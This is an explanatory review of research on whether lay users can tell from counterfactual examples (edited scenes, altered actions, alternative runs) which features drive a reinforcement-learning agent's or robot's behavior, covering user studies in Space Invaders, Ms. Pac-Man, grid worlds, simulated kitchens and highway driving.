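# Can lay users tell which features drive an agent's behavior from counterfactual examples?

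## What is the lay user being asked to judge?

A counterfactual example shows what an AI system did in one situation and what it would have done if something in that situation had been different. Researchers use these examples to explain agents, which are AI systems that repeatedly observe a situation and choose an action, such as a household robot or a program that plays a video game. They often show the examples to lay users, meaning people without training in machine learning, though some of them know the task well. The researchers hope these users can tell from the comparison which feature of the situation drove the agent's behavior. If they can, their answers could help a buyer decide where to rely on an agent, and could even be used to retrain it.

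Suppose a household robot carries a ceramic mug across the kitchen but drops a glass one. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot observes into an action. A feature is any nameable property of the scene, such as the mug's material, its color, or the presence of a cat on the table. The robot learned its policy in training, and nobody programmed a rule about glass, so neither the owner nor the manufacturer can look up why it dropped the glass mug. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example adapted here, a hypothetical robot that has seen only ceramic and metal mugs and crashes when its owner sends it for a glass one. The paper also reports a test of whether people can correct such a robot by naming what it should ignore.

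A robot's owner who asks "Why did it drop the mug?" could be asking at least three questions: what the robot responds to, what it should respond to, or what happens physically when a gripper closes on glass. Experimenters have to distinguish these questions because an answer can be right for one and wrong for another.

### Behavior, task and world

Let s be a situation, described by a list of features, and let π(s) be the action that the policy π chooses there. Make a copy s′ in which feature i has some other value and every other feature keeps the value it had. Feature i is behavior-relevant in s if, for at least one such copy,

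π(s′) ≠ π(s).

A counterfactual state is an edited situation in which the agent chooses a different action. In a counterfactual demonstration, experimenters edit the opening scene, let the agent run from there, and show the whole run beside the original. Both rest on an older idea about causes. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1973 that we think of a cause as "something that makes a difference", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the thought back to Hume. Lewis later extended it to chance events, where the cause makes the effect much more probable than it would have been otherwise. The same extension works for policies that choose partly at random, since experimenters can compare the probabilities of the actions instead of the actions themselves.

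Task-relevance applies the same test to a different function, π*(s), which is the action the user wants in s. Feature i is task-relevant in s if π*(s′) ≠ π*(s) for at least one copy s′. A feature can meet both definitions, only the first, only the second, or neither, and a single robot can exhibit all four cases.

| | Task-relevant | Not task-relevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Behavior-relevant** | Position of the mug: the robot reaches to where the mug stands, as the owner wants | Material of the mug: the robot carries ceramic and drops glass, and the owner wants both carried |
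| **Not behavior-relevant** | Fullness of the mug: the owner wants a full mug to travel slowly, and the robot moves at one speed | Color of the wall: it changes neither the robot's action nor the owner's wish |

The upper right cell holds spurious features, which change what the agent does although they should not. If the same robot belonged to someone who regards the glass vessel as a cup, and who meant by "get my mug" that the robot should leave cups alone, material would be task-relevant and move to the left column. It would stay in the upper row because the policy has not changed. Anyone who can run the robot on edited scenes can determine the row without consulting the owner, but determining the column requires knowing what the owner wants. Peng and colleagues make this point in terms of reward, the numerical score that defines a task in training. They note that the user's reward may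 differ from the one behind the policy, so nobody can know beforehand which features are irrelevant.

Current robots commonly rely on spurious features. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports tests of a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. The policy succeeded 95.4 percent of the time on a set of long simulated tasks, but in 66.6 percent of 500 runs when only the non-essential color, texture or size of the objects changed. With similar changes on three other sets of tasks, success ranged from 84.8 to 97.8 percent, so how much such features matter depends heavily on the task. The policy in *Leap-VLA* (2026) did worst under extreme lighting (53.5 percent success) and on unfamiliar table textures (55.6 percent). In one run on a dark table, the arm handled the wrong bowl and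 left the right one where it was.

What causes what in the world is a third question, and its answer can differ greatly from the answers to the other two, as the video game Pong shows. The opposing paddle in Pong follows the ball up and down, so the ball causes the opponent's movement, and a good player should watch the ball. But Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that agents trained on the game learn to estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. The agents play worse when the opponent is hidden or moves differently. They were built with standard methods from before 2025, but the robot results above are of the same type. Someone who says that the ball controls the rally is therefore describing the game accurately but not the agent. Similarly, a person who knows that wet glass is slippery may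 think the robot loosened its grip on the mug for that reason, when the policy in fact responded to how a transparent rim looks to the camera. Why people tend to make this substitution is a question about human causal reasoning, which is discussed later.

### What one comparison can prove

Suppose two scenes differ only in the mug's material, and the robot carries one mug and drops the other. This shows that the material drives the robot's action in this scene, because the definition requires only one copy with a different action. Other scenes have to be checked separately, since the robot may handle glass well from a lower shelf. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found experts skipping this check. Researchers had looked at heat maps of the game Breakout, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influence the agent. They saw a bright patch around a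 gap in the bricks and inferred that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. When Atrey and colleagues shifted or mirrored the bricks, the highlighting did not follow the gap to its new position. They also collected 46 claims about agents based on such maps, from 11 papers, and only 3 came with more direct experimental evidence.

The inference also assumes that the same scene would produce the same action twice. The 2026 failure-detection paper includes a physical arm that its developers tuned on 50 demonstrations with a green cup and then tested with a black one. One set of recorded runs with the green cup contained 20 successes and 10 failures, and the objects' positions varied from run to run. A single green success paired with a black failure is therefore weak evidence that color caused the failure. Stronger evidence would require repeated runs, or a simulator that fixes the random elements.

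A pair with no change in behavior is much weaker evidence. If an edit turns the ceramic mug into a metal one and the robot carries that too, material is still behavior-relevant, because a glass mug would have changed what the robot did. One value that changes the action is enough to show that a feature is relevant, but the feature is irrelevant only if no value changes the action. VIMA, a simulated tabletop where Peng and colleagues ran part of their study, has 29 shapes and 81 colors. If an object can take any of them, 28 + 80 = 108 edits change only its shape or only its color, and a pair with no change in behavior shows that one of those edits makes no difference in one scene.

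Pairs that differ in several features isolate none of them. Replacing a glass mug with a ceramic one, for example, can change the weight, color and handle along with the material. Atrey and colleagues use the term "fat-hand" for edits that are meant to alter one thing but also alter others. Such a pair shows less than a viewer may think. If the agent acts differently in the two scenes and the features are changed one at a time, the action must switch at some step, so at least one feature matters in at least one of the intermediate scenes. That feature need not matter in the original scene, and the pair doesn't show which feature it is. This problem arose in the baseline condition of *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), where the experimenters searched 25 million recorded moments of the game Space Invaders for the nearest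 one in which the agent acted differently. The result was always a real game frame, but sometimes it had many aliens added or removed, or came from after the game had restarted. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), a study of image classifiers, concludes by calling for counterfactuals that alter only relevant attributes.

Clean single edits can still mislead when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose the robot drops any mug that is glass or wet, and the owner hands it a wet glass one. The robot would still drop the mug if it were wet ceramic or dry glass. By the definition above, neither feature is behavior-relevant in this scene, even though together they fully explain the accident. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and their stock example is several assassins who shoot the same victim at once.

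The formal fix is to let a set of features count as the cause. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) adopts Halpern and Pearl's definition, in which a cause is a smallest set of features whose joint change alters the outcome, possibly with other features held at their actual values. The ordinary "but for" test is the special case in which no other features need to be held fixed. For the wet glass mug, the cause is the pair, and each member has a responsibility of 1/2, because responsibility is one divided by the size of the smallest such set. Without the requirement that the set be smallest, as *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) points out, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire whenever dropping the match does.

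Overdetermination can be common in neural networks. Chockler and colleagues hid all but one region of a photograph and checked whether the classifier ResNet50 still gave the same label with at least 90 percent of its original confidence. Of 3,923 photographs, 1,871 had two or more separate regions that were each enough to pass this test. In a similar test without the confidence requirement, part of a tennis player's shorts was enough for the label "racket". A vision transformer, a newer design than ResNet50, had fewer such images. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes the problem this creates for a viewer who relies on deletion, which is that removing a small patch may not lower the classifier's confidence even when that patch alone is enough for the label. To find the second cause, someone has to edit both causes together, or try the same edit in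 a scene where the other cause is absent.

### How experimenters score the answers

The most direct test is to have people choose features from a list. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), 81 participants in three groups saw states from agents that play Ms. Pac-Man, with the action each agent chose, and picked up to two of six objects as most important to the agent's strategy. One group saw no explanations, and the other two each saw edited states from a different method. Participants earned a point only if they picked the right object and no wrong one, though they could also pick Pac-Man, since every agent depends on its position. This scoring penalizes people who pick extra objects to be safe, whereas a rule that only required the right object would reward them.

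The probability of guessing correctly from such a list depends on how the user guesses. There are 21 ways to choose one or two objects out of six, and 2 of them count as correct, so a user who picks evenly among all 21 is right 9.5 percent of the time. A user who always names a single object is right one time in six. Peng and colleagues also allowed the answer "none", for cases where the true cause was missing from the list. That option matters in practice because someone always has to choose which features to list, and they may leave out the true cause.

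Other experimenters ask people to spot a flawed agent. In the 2021 Space Invaders study, 60 people who were not machine-learning experts decided which of two agents was malfunctioning, and then which of four things it could not see: aliens, bullets, its own ship or the barriers. The probability of guessing both correctly is 1/2 × 1/4, or 12.5 percent. Each participant answered once after watching videos and again after seeing explanations, so the first answers served as the baseline.

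In next-action prediction, participants say what the agent will do in a new situation. *CausalXRL* (2026) includes an experiment on a strategy game in which experts chose among eight possible plans, so chance was 12.5 percent. One group saw diagrams of the causes at work, while only the control group could look back at earlier states. Because the groups differed in two ways, a difference in their scores can't be attributed to the diagrams alone. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) used eight predictions about an agent in the game StarCraft II, worth 2 points if correct, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 if wrong. Always answering "I don't know" would earn 8 of the 16 points, more than someone could expect from guessing evenly among three or more options. Scores from the two experiments can't be compared without accounting for chance and the scoring rule.

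In goal identification, users judge what an agent is trying to achieve over the long run. For *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a separate Ms. Pac-Man agent for each of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. The 100 participants matched explanations to goals, and guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time. The study compared four kinds of explanation with one another and with chance.

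These tests measure different knowledge. A person can correctly predict that the robot will drop the next glass mug while mistakenly believing that weight is the reason, if the glass mugs are also the heavy ones. They can also know that an agent wants to survive without knowing which objects it responds to. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) describe the trade-offs in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. Next actions are easy to verify, but they can be easy to guess and reveal little about behavior that unfolds over hundreds of steps. Goals are easy to score but require several trained agents. Sub-goals would suit long tasks, but there is no agreed definition of a sub-goal. Gyevnar and Towers also propose asking which change to the scene would alter the action, which is almost exactly the definition of behavior-relevance. Counterfactual examples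 often contain the answer to that question, so a fair test has to use scenes that the examples did not cover.

### Where the correct answer comes from

An experimenter can either build in the cause of an agent's behavior or measure it. The cleanest way to build one in is to mask part of the input. The flawed Space Invaders agent never received the region of the screen containing its own ship, so no change to the ship's image there could alter its action. Even then, choosing what to mask took some trial and error. An agent that could not see bullets revealed its flaw by hiding under the barriers, and one that could not see the barriers played as before because it had learned their positions in training.

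Planting a feature through reward gives less control over what the agent uses. The Ms. Pac-Man studies trained agents to value different things, such as power pills or staying alive, and took the rewarded thing as the correct answer. This is sound when users are asked to identify the agent's goal, but it is an assumption when they are asked which features the agent uses, because reward determines what training encourages, not which cues the policy picks up. In Pong, for example, agents are rewarded for winning points but come to depend on the opponent's paddle. Similarly, a Ms. Pac-Man agent rewarded only for power pills may well respond to ghosts, because they can end its game before it reaches a pill.

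Measuring by intervention avoids the assumption. Blüml and colleagues changed values in the game's memory so that, for instance, the Pong opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent. Robotics researchers can now do this at scale with LIBERO-Plus, which *DIVA* (2026) describes as a set of 10,030 variants of simulated robot tasks, each assigned to one of seven factors, including camera angle, lighting, background texture and the wording of the instruction. Success rates by factor show which factors matter to a policy overall, but they do not identify the cause in a given scene. One factor, object layout, also covers both adding distracting objects and moving the target, and moving the target should change what the robot does. Experiments with people have mostly used simpler environments. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that counterfactual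 methods for agents trained by reward have so far been applied only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

A known correct answer and a chance level are still not quite enough, because people do not guess evenly. With one kind of explanation in the goal study, participants chose "survive" 144 times out of 400 and "eat energy pills and ghosts" 59 times, though each was correct 100 times. Someone who guessed at those rates without any insight would be right on 36 percent of the questions where "survive" was the answer and 15 percent of those where "eat energy pills and ghosts" was. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend including a group that sees no explanation, to check what people would have answered anyway.

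Many researchers ask participants how well they understood the agent, which is much easier than testing them. Gyevnar and Towers object that such ratings capture opinion and may shift with the wording of the question and with who is answering. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues had already warned that such ratings can mislead. Two studies support the warning. In the goal study, participants' ratings of their own understanding and of how easy the task was did not correlate with accuracy for any of the four explanations. In *GANterfactual-RL*, the 23 people who saw the better of the two kinds of edited state identified the important objects more often than the 30 who saw none, but were no more satisfied with what they had been shown. Gyevnar and Towers would keep the ratings but add a scored task, so that any gap between confidence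 and accuracy can be reported as a finding.

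## Do edited scenes help people see what an agent responds to?

In at least four experiments, researchers have shown lay users edited scenes from an agent's task and scored their answers against known facts about the agent. Well-made edits helped, sometimes a great deal, but poor ones did not. Accuracy stayed low when the agent was responding to a feature that the task did not need, which is the case that matters most to someone who wants to correct a robot.

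### How to make a counterfactual state

Someone who suspects that glass is the problem can swap the mug by hand. A program that has to find the edit itself is given a situation s, in which the agent chooses action a, and a different action a′. It searches for a situation s′ that differs from s as little as possible and in which the agent chooses a′, written π(s′) = a′.

In a video game the situation is a picture, which makes the search for a counterfactual harder. Pixel changes too small for anyone to see can flip a neural network's choice, but they would explain nothing. For the Space Invaders study in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues tried an existing method that edits pixels directly. It produced either an unchanged picture or one full of specks like snow.

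They searched the agent's internal representation instead. The policy network turns each frame into 256 numbers, and turns those numbers into a probability for every action. A helper network compresses the 256 numbers to 128, in such a way that nearby points stand for similar and realistic internal states. Let z₀ be the point that corresponds to the real frame. The program starts there and moves in small steps to a point z that makes this sum small:

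‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − p(a′ | z)),

where p(a′ | z) is the probability that the agent gives to a′ at z. The squared distance grows as z moves away from the real frame, and the logarithm falls as a′ becomes more likely, so the program settles on a nearby point where a′ is more probable than before.

Another network then generates the new frame from the action probabilities at z and a short description of the original frame. Training removes from this description only the information that would help predict the agent's action. An object that doesn't affect the agent's actions should therefore stay where it was, which mattered a great deal in the experiment.

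The generated pictures look fairly realistic but contain errors. Thirty lay participants rated frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, generated frames 4.00, and frames from a stripped-down version of the program 1.93. Small objects such as bullets sometimes vanish, and one picture from the game Seaquest has two submarines, though the game only ever has one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reproduces a picture that is meant to show the agent moving left in Ms. Pac-Man, but Ms. Pac-Man is missing from the board.

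### The agent that could not see its own ship

In the main experiment, 60 lay users had to identify which of two Space Invaders agents received no image of its own ship. The two agents scored about equally well. The users played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent, and made a first guess. A facilitator then explained the idea of an edited scene, using the example of a self-driving car that would go straight instead of turning right if a tree had fallen across the side road.

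Each participant then studied 20 scenes, ten from each agent, for at least 30 seconds each. Every scene came with an edited version and a colored overlay that highlighted the differences. Participants ticked which of four objects they thought the agent attended to. At the end, they saw a chart of their ticks for each agent and guessed again, but could not go back to the scenes or videos.

Half of them saw generated images. The other half saw the nearest real frame in which the agent had acted differently.

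| | Generated images (30 people) | Nearest real frames (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the flawed agent, before | 17 (57%) | 19 (63%) |
| Picked the flawed agent, after | 27 (90%) | 14 (47%) |
| Could not tell, before and after | 3, then 1 | 2, then 7 |
| Also named the ship, before | 0 | 0 |
| Also named the ship, after | 18 (60%) | 5 (17%) |

The number of correct answers fell for the real frames, although one passage of the paper states that both kinds of image significantly improved identification.

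Olson and colleagues used a test meant for separate groups, although the same people answered twice. The test should instead compare how many people switched in each direction. With generated images, only three people failed to pick the flawed agent at the end, so at most three switched from right to wrong, while 10 to 13 switched from wrong to right. An exact test gives a p-value between 0.002 and 0.021, depending on the exact numbers who switched, which were not reported, so the improvement is still significant at the usual 0.05 level. With real frames, the fall in correct answers would not be significant at that level under any pattern of switching that fits the counts.

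The comparison between the groups is more convincing evidence. Both groups had the same videos, tutorial and chart, and the real-frame group started slightly ahead. Afterwards, 27 people in the edited-scene group picked the right agent, compared with 14 in the real-frame group. The experimenters used different rules for choosing the alternative action in the two groups, but for real frames they picked the rule that gave the best-looking examples.

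The result for real frames is less clear. Five of the 30 people who saw them (17 percent) then named the ship, and guessing at random would produce about four correct answers (12.5 percent). But none of the 60 participants named the ship beforehand, when random guessing would have produced seven or eight correct answers. The videos evidently led people to suspect something else. One participant, for example, suspected the barriers because they had more damage on the ship's side. The rate of lucky guesses may therefore have been well below 12.5 percent, and some of the five may have learned something.

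### Highlights and the summary chart

The program makes the highlights by subtracting one picture from the other, blurring the result and laying it over the original in a bright color, so they add no information about the agent beyond what is in the two pictures. They direct the eye to the change, which helps when it is a few pixels wide. After every scene, participants reported what they had relied on. With generated images, the most common answer was "mostly highlights" (204 of 600 answers). With real frames, it was that they had relied equally on the highlights and the changed picture (236 of 600). Highlights work badly when the whole picture shifts. In the game Crazy Climber, the climber stays at one height while the building scrolls past, so a small step lights up most of the screen.

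The chart added up 20 judgments, too many for anyone to keep in mind. The participant who suspected the barriers dropped the idea after seeing how often they had ticked barriers for that agent. In pilot runs, people felt overwhelmed when they could return to individual scenes while answering, so Olson and colleagues removed that option.

Everyone in the study had both aids, so the experiment can't show how many of the 27 would have succeeded with pictures alone. Participants' opinions can't show this either, because all 60 called the explanations useful, including the 30 who saw the real frames.

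### Reasoning from causes, or noticing what never moved

The 18 people who named the ship could have reasoned from causes. They might have seen from a scene that the agent would have moved right if a certain alien were missing, concluded that aliens matter, and found no scene that gave a similar reason to think the ship mattered. But they could also have noticed that the ship never moved in the images generated for the flawed agent, whereas it often moved in the real frames. *GANterfactual-RL*, the 2023 Ms. Pac-Man study by Huber, Demmler and colleagues, points out that noticing this is enough to solve the task. The chart makes the task even easier, because someone who ticks whatever changed will end up with a very short bar for the ship.

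Data on validity support the simpler account. Huber and colleagues applied Olson's method to the same two Space Invaders agents and fed the edited frames back to them. The normal agent chose the action the edit was meant to produce 18 percent of the time, and the flawed agent did so 17 percent of the time. The game has six actions, so edits unrelated to the intended action would succeed about 17 percent of the time. If the images in the user study were similar, most of the captions were false, and a participant who reasoned carefully from "the agent would move right here" was usually starting from a false claim.

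The real frames came from the game itself, and the agent had actually taken the other action in them, apart from some random moves that the experimenters mixed in during recording. These frames were more realistic than the generated ones and almost certainly more valid, yet people did much worse with them. The generated images had the advantage that they stayed close to the original scene and left the ship unchanged.

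There are reasons to be cautious about the 17 and 18 percent figures. Huber and colleagues retrained the method and tested it on other scenes. They also gave the agent four copies of each edited frame instead of the four successive frames it normally receives. The agent therefore saw a frozen game, which may have lowered the figures. The user study also included only edits that involved a large change in the agent's internal representation. It had no group that saw the same pictures without any mention of actions, though such a group would have tested the question directly.

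Noticing what never moves is still a reasonable strategy here. The ship stays put because the program has learned from millions of frames that its position doesn't help predict what the flawed agent does. But the strategy only finds features that an agent ignores everywhere. It doesn't show a user which of the remaining objects made the agent turn left. It would also fail on the robot that drops glass mugs, because that robot doesn't miss a feature but responds to an extra one, the mug's material. Its owner would see the material change in some pictures and the mug's position change in others, with nothing to mark the material as the mistake.

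### Pac-Man agents that see everything

Huber and colleagues designed their experiment so that this strategy would not be enough. Their three Ms. Pac-Man agents all received the full screen but were trained with different rewards. One was rewarded for the normal game score, in which blue ghosts are worth the most, one for eating power pills, and one for staying alive. The 81 participants had to name the object that mattered most to each agent, under the scoring rule described earlier.

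The study also introduced a new way to edit frames using image translation, a technique that can turn the horses in a photograph into zebras while leaving the field unchanged. The experimenters sorted recorded frames by the action the agent chose, then trained a generator to turn, for example, a "left" frame into a "right" frame. Training penalized frames that did not look like the game, frames that a classifier did not assign to the target action, and frames that the generator could not turn back into the original. The classifier only approximates the agent, so it can assign an edited frame to the target action even if the edit doesn't change what the agent does. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agents chose the target action in 46 to 59 percent of cases with the new method, compared with 20 to 28 percent with Olson's method. In Space Invaders, the new method reached 53 to 70 percent.

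Participants saw five important moments from each agent's play. Those in the two counterfactual groups could drag a slider that gradually turned each moment into its edited version.

| | People kept, of 30 recruited | Mean score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No edited states | 30 | 0.80 |
| Olson's method | 28 | 1.18 |
| New method | 23 | 1.65 |

Random answers would average 0.5 if people always named one object and 0.2 if they always named two. So the group without edited states had already learned something from watching, and the group using the new method scored roughly twice as high (p = 0.001). The evidence that the new method beats Olson's is weaker, because the p-value of 0.038 comes from a one-sided test and a two-sided test would not reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

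The experimenters expected Olson's images to mislead people and make them score lower than the group that saw no edited states. Instead, the people who saw the images scored higher. The experimenters tested only for a drop, so the result does not establish that the images helped, but it makes serious harm unlikely.

The uneven exclusions are a bigger concern. Huber and colleagues dropped people who wrote nonsense, hurried, or never looked at the edited states, but the last rule could not exclude anyone from the group that was shown no edited states. Inattentive people may therefore have stayed in that group and lowered its average. If we make the harsh assumption that every excluded person would have scored zero, the average falls to 1.27 for the new method and 1.10 for Olson's method, compared with 0.80 for the group without edited states. The benefit of edited states still looks fairly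 safe, but most of the gap between the two methods disappears.

Better knowledge of what an agent responds to did not help people choose between agents. The same participants compared the agents in pairs and picked the one they thought would score more points or survive longer, and no group did significantly better than another. On average, the agent that avoided ghosts survived for 6,490 moves and scored 944 points, whereas the agent that hunted blue ghosts survived for 708 moves and scored 2,036. Someone could correctly see that the first agent avoids ghosts, assume that surviving longer means scoring more, and pick the wrong agent. Edited scenes may show what an agent responds to, but people also need to know the task to judge whether that is good for a given purpose.

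### Would fully valid edits help more?

If false captions were the main obstacle, edits that always deliver the promised action should make a large difference. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) tests such a method. Instead of drawing a new scene, the program starts from the present one, tries out sequences of actions in the simulator, and keeps only the resulting situations in which the agent chooses a′. It ranks these situations higher if they take few steps to reach, if the agent is likely to get to them by its own choices, and if random events seldom spoil them. Validity is therefore 100 percent, but the program found an edit in only 75 percent of cases in one environment and 81 percent in the other. The failures were mostly cases where a well-trained agent would never choose the requested action.

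Gajcin and Dusparic's user study used a five-by-five grid where an agent shoots a dragon and may have to chop down trees or walls on the way. Of the 153 people recruited, 121 passed the attention checks. The 58 who saw edits made with Huber's method, which had a validity of 58 percent in this environment, later predicted the agents' actions correctly 70.9 percent of the time. The 63 who saw the fully valid edits were correct 76.2 percent of the time (p = 0.0185, one-sided).

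The gain of five percentage points is small given how much validity rose, and higher validity may not have caused it, since the new edits also changed fewer features. The study had no group without edited scenes, so it can't show whether either kind helped at all. Guessing at random among the six actions (moving in four directions, chopping and shooting) would be right about 17 percent of the time, but anyone who understands the rules would do much better than that, even without edited scenes. For example, they could guess that an agent lined up with the dragon, with nothing in between, will probably shoot.

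Participants again had trouble choosing an agent for a purpose. One agent walked around walls to keep costs low, and the other chopped through them to save time. Participants said which agent they would pick for each goal, and guessing would be right half the time. They were right in 53 percent of cases with the fully valid edits and 59 percent with the others, but the difference was not significant.

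The Space Invaders and Pac-Man agents learned with methods from the mid-2010s, and all of these environments are small. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, a 2026 comparison on a simulated bike-sharing network, suggests that edits become harder to understand as the situation gets more complex. Its agent receives 38 features, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station, and decides how many bikes to move and where. Edits made with Huber's method changed about 26 features (69 percent) on average, and 18 percent of the edits were impossible, for instance because a station held more bikes than it had room for. RACCER's edits were all possible, but they still changed about 12 features (31 percent) and took over three minutes each to compute. Both methods changed far more than the single feature that would let a user say which one mattered, and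 the researchers call for user studies to test whether such edits help people.

Experimenters can directly test whether a suspected feature drives a current system's behavior. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes such a test for driving models that write out their reasons before they steer. The experimenters take the object that the model gave as its reason, erase it from the camera image, run the model again, and compare the new path with the old one. They report the change relative to the effect of blanking the cameras, because some models react more strongly than others to any change in the image. This kind of test could filter out false captions before lay users see them.

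### When the agent misses something it did not need

The most recent of the four experiments is also the most informative about spurious features. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained agents to make coffee in a simulated kitchen and then altered the kitchen. They used deliberately odd recipes, with ingredients such as lava, so that participants could not rely on what they knew about coffee. They also trained each agent in a single fixed layout so that a small change would disrupt its behavior.

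Singh and colleagues' agents, built on DreamerV3, learn a world model, a network that predicts the next picture from the current one and an action. The researchers added a reverse world model, trained on the same recordings played backwards. Given an action the user would have preferred and the situation it would have led to, the reverse model draws the situation that should have come before. The result is a picture of how the kitchen would have to look for the agent to take that action. The paper does not report validity, which is how often the agent would take the preferred action in the drawn scene.

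All 70 participants watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture, while the other 33 had only the video and snapshots. Everyone then named the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random answer had a 1 in 16 chance, or about 6 percent, of being correct.

| What the experimenters did | With generated pictures | Without |
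|---|---|---|
| Moved an object the recipe needed | 86% | 33% |
| Removed an object the recipe needed | 84% | 42% |
| Blocked an object the recipe needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27% | 3% |
| All four together | 65% | 27% |

The pictures helped in every scenario, and each difference is statistically significant on its own. But when the recipe did not need the missing object, only 10 of the 37 people with pictures found the cause. Only 1 of the 33 people without pictures found it, fewer than the two expected by chance.

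In the other three scenarios, people could sometimes find the right answer by reasoning about the task, without understanding the policy. For example, if the recipe calls for milk and the agent has none, something has probably happened to the cow. This may explain why people without pictures scored between 27 and 42 percent in those scenarios. When the recipe does not need the object, the same reasoning leads people away from the right answer. The object is then a spurious feature, meaning that its absence changes the agent's behavior when it should not. This scenario therefore comes closest to showing whether people have learned something about the agent that they could not have worked out from the task.

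Identifying the feature that drives a robot's behavior is most useful when that feature should not matter. If a robot fails because the milk is gone, its owner will probably replace the milk whether or not they understand the robot. If it fails because someone has moved a plant that used to stand near the stove, the owner has little reason to put the plant back, and the robot may fail again in any kitchen without one. Peng and colleagues propose that users correct the robot by naming features that should not matter, but the owner can do this only if they think of the plant.

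Surprisingly, 27 of the 37 people with pictures missed it. The reverse model was trained only on the kitchen with the object in place, so its pictures should have included the object, and people should have been able to find what was missing by comparing them with the snapshots. Perhaps they overlooked the difference, or saw it and dismissed it because making coffee does not require that object. The participants explained their choices in writing, but Singh and colleagues did not analyze the explanations. People with pictures spent an average of 4.4 minutes on this scenario, compared with 2.9 to 3.7 on the others, which suggests that they at least found it puzzling.

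The design leaves some doubt about what the pictures contributed, because people without them had less to look at and no group received extra pictures of another kind. Each agent had trained in one unchanging kitchen, so a plain photograph of that kitchen might have worked just as well. Participants were also asked what someone had tampered with, which they could answer by spotting the difference between two pictures, much as participants in the Space Invaders study could succeed by noticing that the ship stayed still. A harder test would use an agent that had trained in many kitchens and still depended on the plant.

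The 27 percent also comes from one object in one kitchen, and the 90 percent in Space Invaders comes from one hidden ship. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, note that none of the flaw-finding studies they reviewed, including Olson's, compares explanation methods on a controlled set of malfunctions. They propose a benchmark that would, with several planted faults and a no-explanation condition, but it would use a language model instead of a human user. They acknowledge that an explanation that helps a language model find a fault may not help a person.

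## Does it help to see other actions or whole alternative runs?

An edited scene changes what the agent observes but keeps its policy fixed. Some researchers instead keep the scene and change what the agent does, while others show whole runs from places where viewers have not seen the agent before. In experiments with lay users, both approaches have mostly helped less than the better edited scenes did. The clearest gains came when a written sentence named the cause.

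Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, use the example of a car crash to make the case for changing actions. Two edited scenes show that the car would not have crashed in the lane to its left or right. But another vehicle was in the left lane, so the car could only have moved right. A changed list of actions reveals this, but the edited scenes don't.

To edit actions, experimenters go back k steps from the failure, to the situation xₙ₋ₖ. They replace some of the agent's subsequent actions aₙ₋ₖ, …, aₙ₋₁, replay the episode, and check whether the failure still occurs. The policy plays no part in the replay because the experimenters choose the actions. The replay can therefore show that moving right would have avoided the crash, but it can't show which feature made the agent stay in its lane. Similarly, someone who learns that the robot would have held on to the mug with a firmer grip knows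 how to prevent the accident, but not that the glass caused the weak grip.

A whole run from a new starting point reveals the policy, since the agent chooses every action. But each action changes the next situation, so one early difference between two runs leads to many later ones. The viewer has to work out which difference came first and follow its effects to the outcome. Even a five-step episode with five possible actions at each step has 5⁵ − 1 = 3,124 alternative action sequences, only 20 of which change a single action.

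### Actions that would have avoided a crash

ACTER takes the last five actions before a crash and searches for alternative sequences that would have avoided it. The search favors sequences that change few actions, change recent ones, and still work if the other cars drive differently. In a highway simulator, ACTER found at least one sequence for 89 percent of 247 crashes, and the sequences changed about 1.5 of the five actions on average.

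Gajcin and Dusparic then split 60 people into two groups. Everyone studied ten crashes. One group saw which action to change and what to replace it with, and the other saw only which action to change. Participants then answered nine usable questions about new crashes, shown without explanations. The published percentages match 30 people, or 270 answers, per group.

| | Saw the replacement action | Saw only which action to change |
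|---|---|---|
| Identified the action to change | 42.59% (115 answers) | 42.22% (114 answers) |
| Corrected the failure | 17.03% (46 answers) | 18.5% (50 answers) |

The paper gives no chance level, and whether 17 percent is better than guessing depends on how the experimenters scored the answers. If only one of the five actions needed changing, a random guess would identify that action 20 percent of the time, its replacement 25 percent of the time, and both 5 percent of the time.

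The near-tie in the first row is unsurprising, because both groups had studied examples that marked the action to change. The second row is a better test, since only one group had seen replacements, and that group did slightly worse. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 8 points worse to 5 points better, and would be somewhat wider if it accounted for each person answering nine questions. The study could easily have missed a gain of a few points, but a gain as large as the 38 points in the coffee-making experiment is very unlikely.

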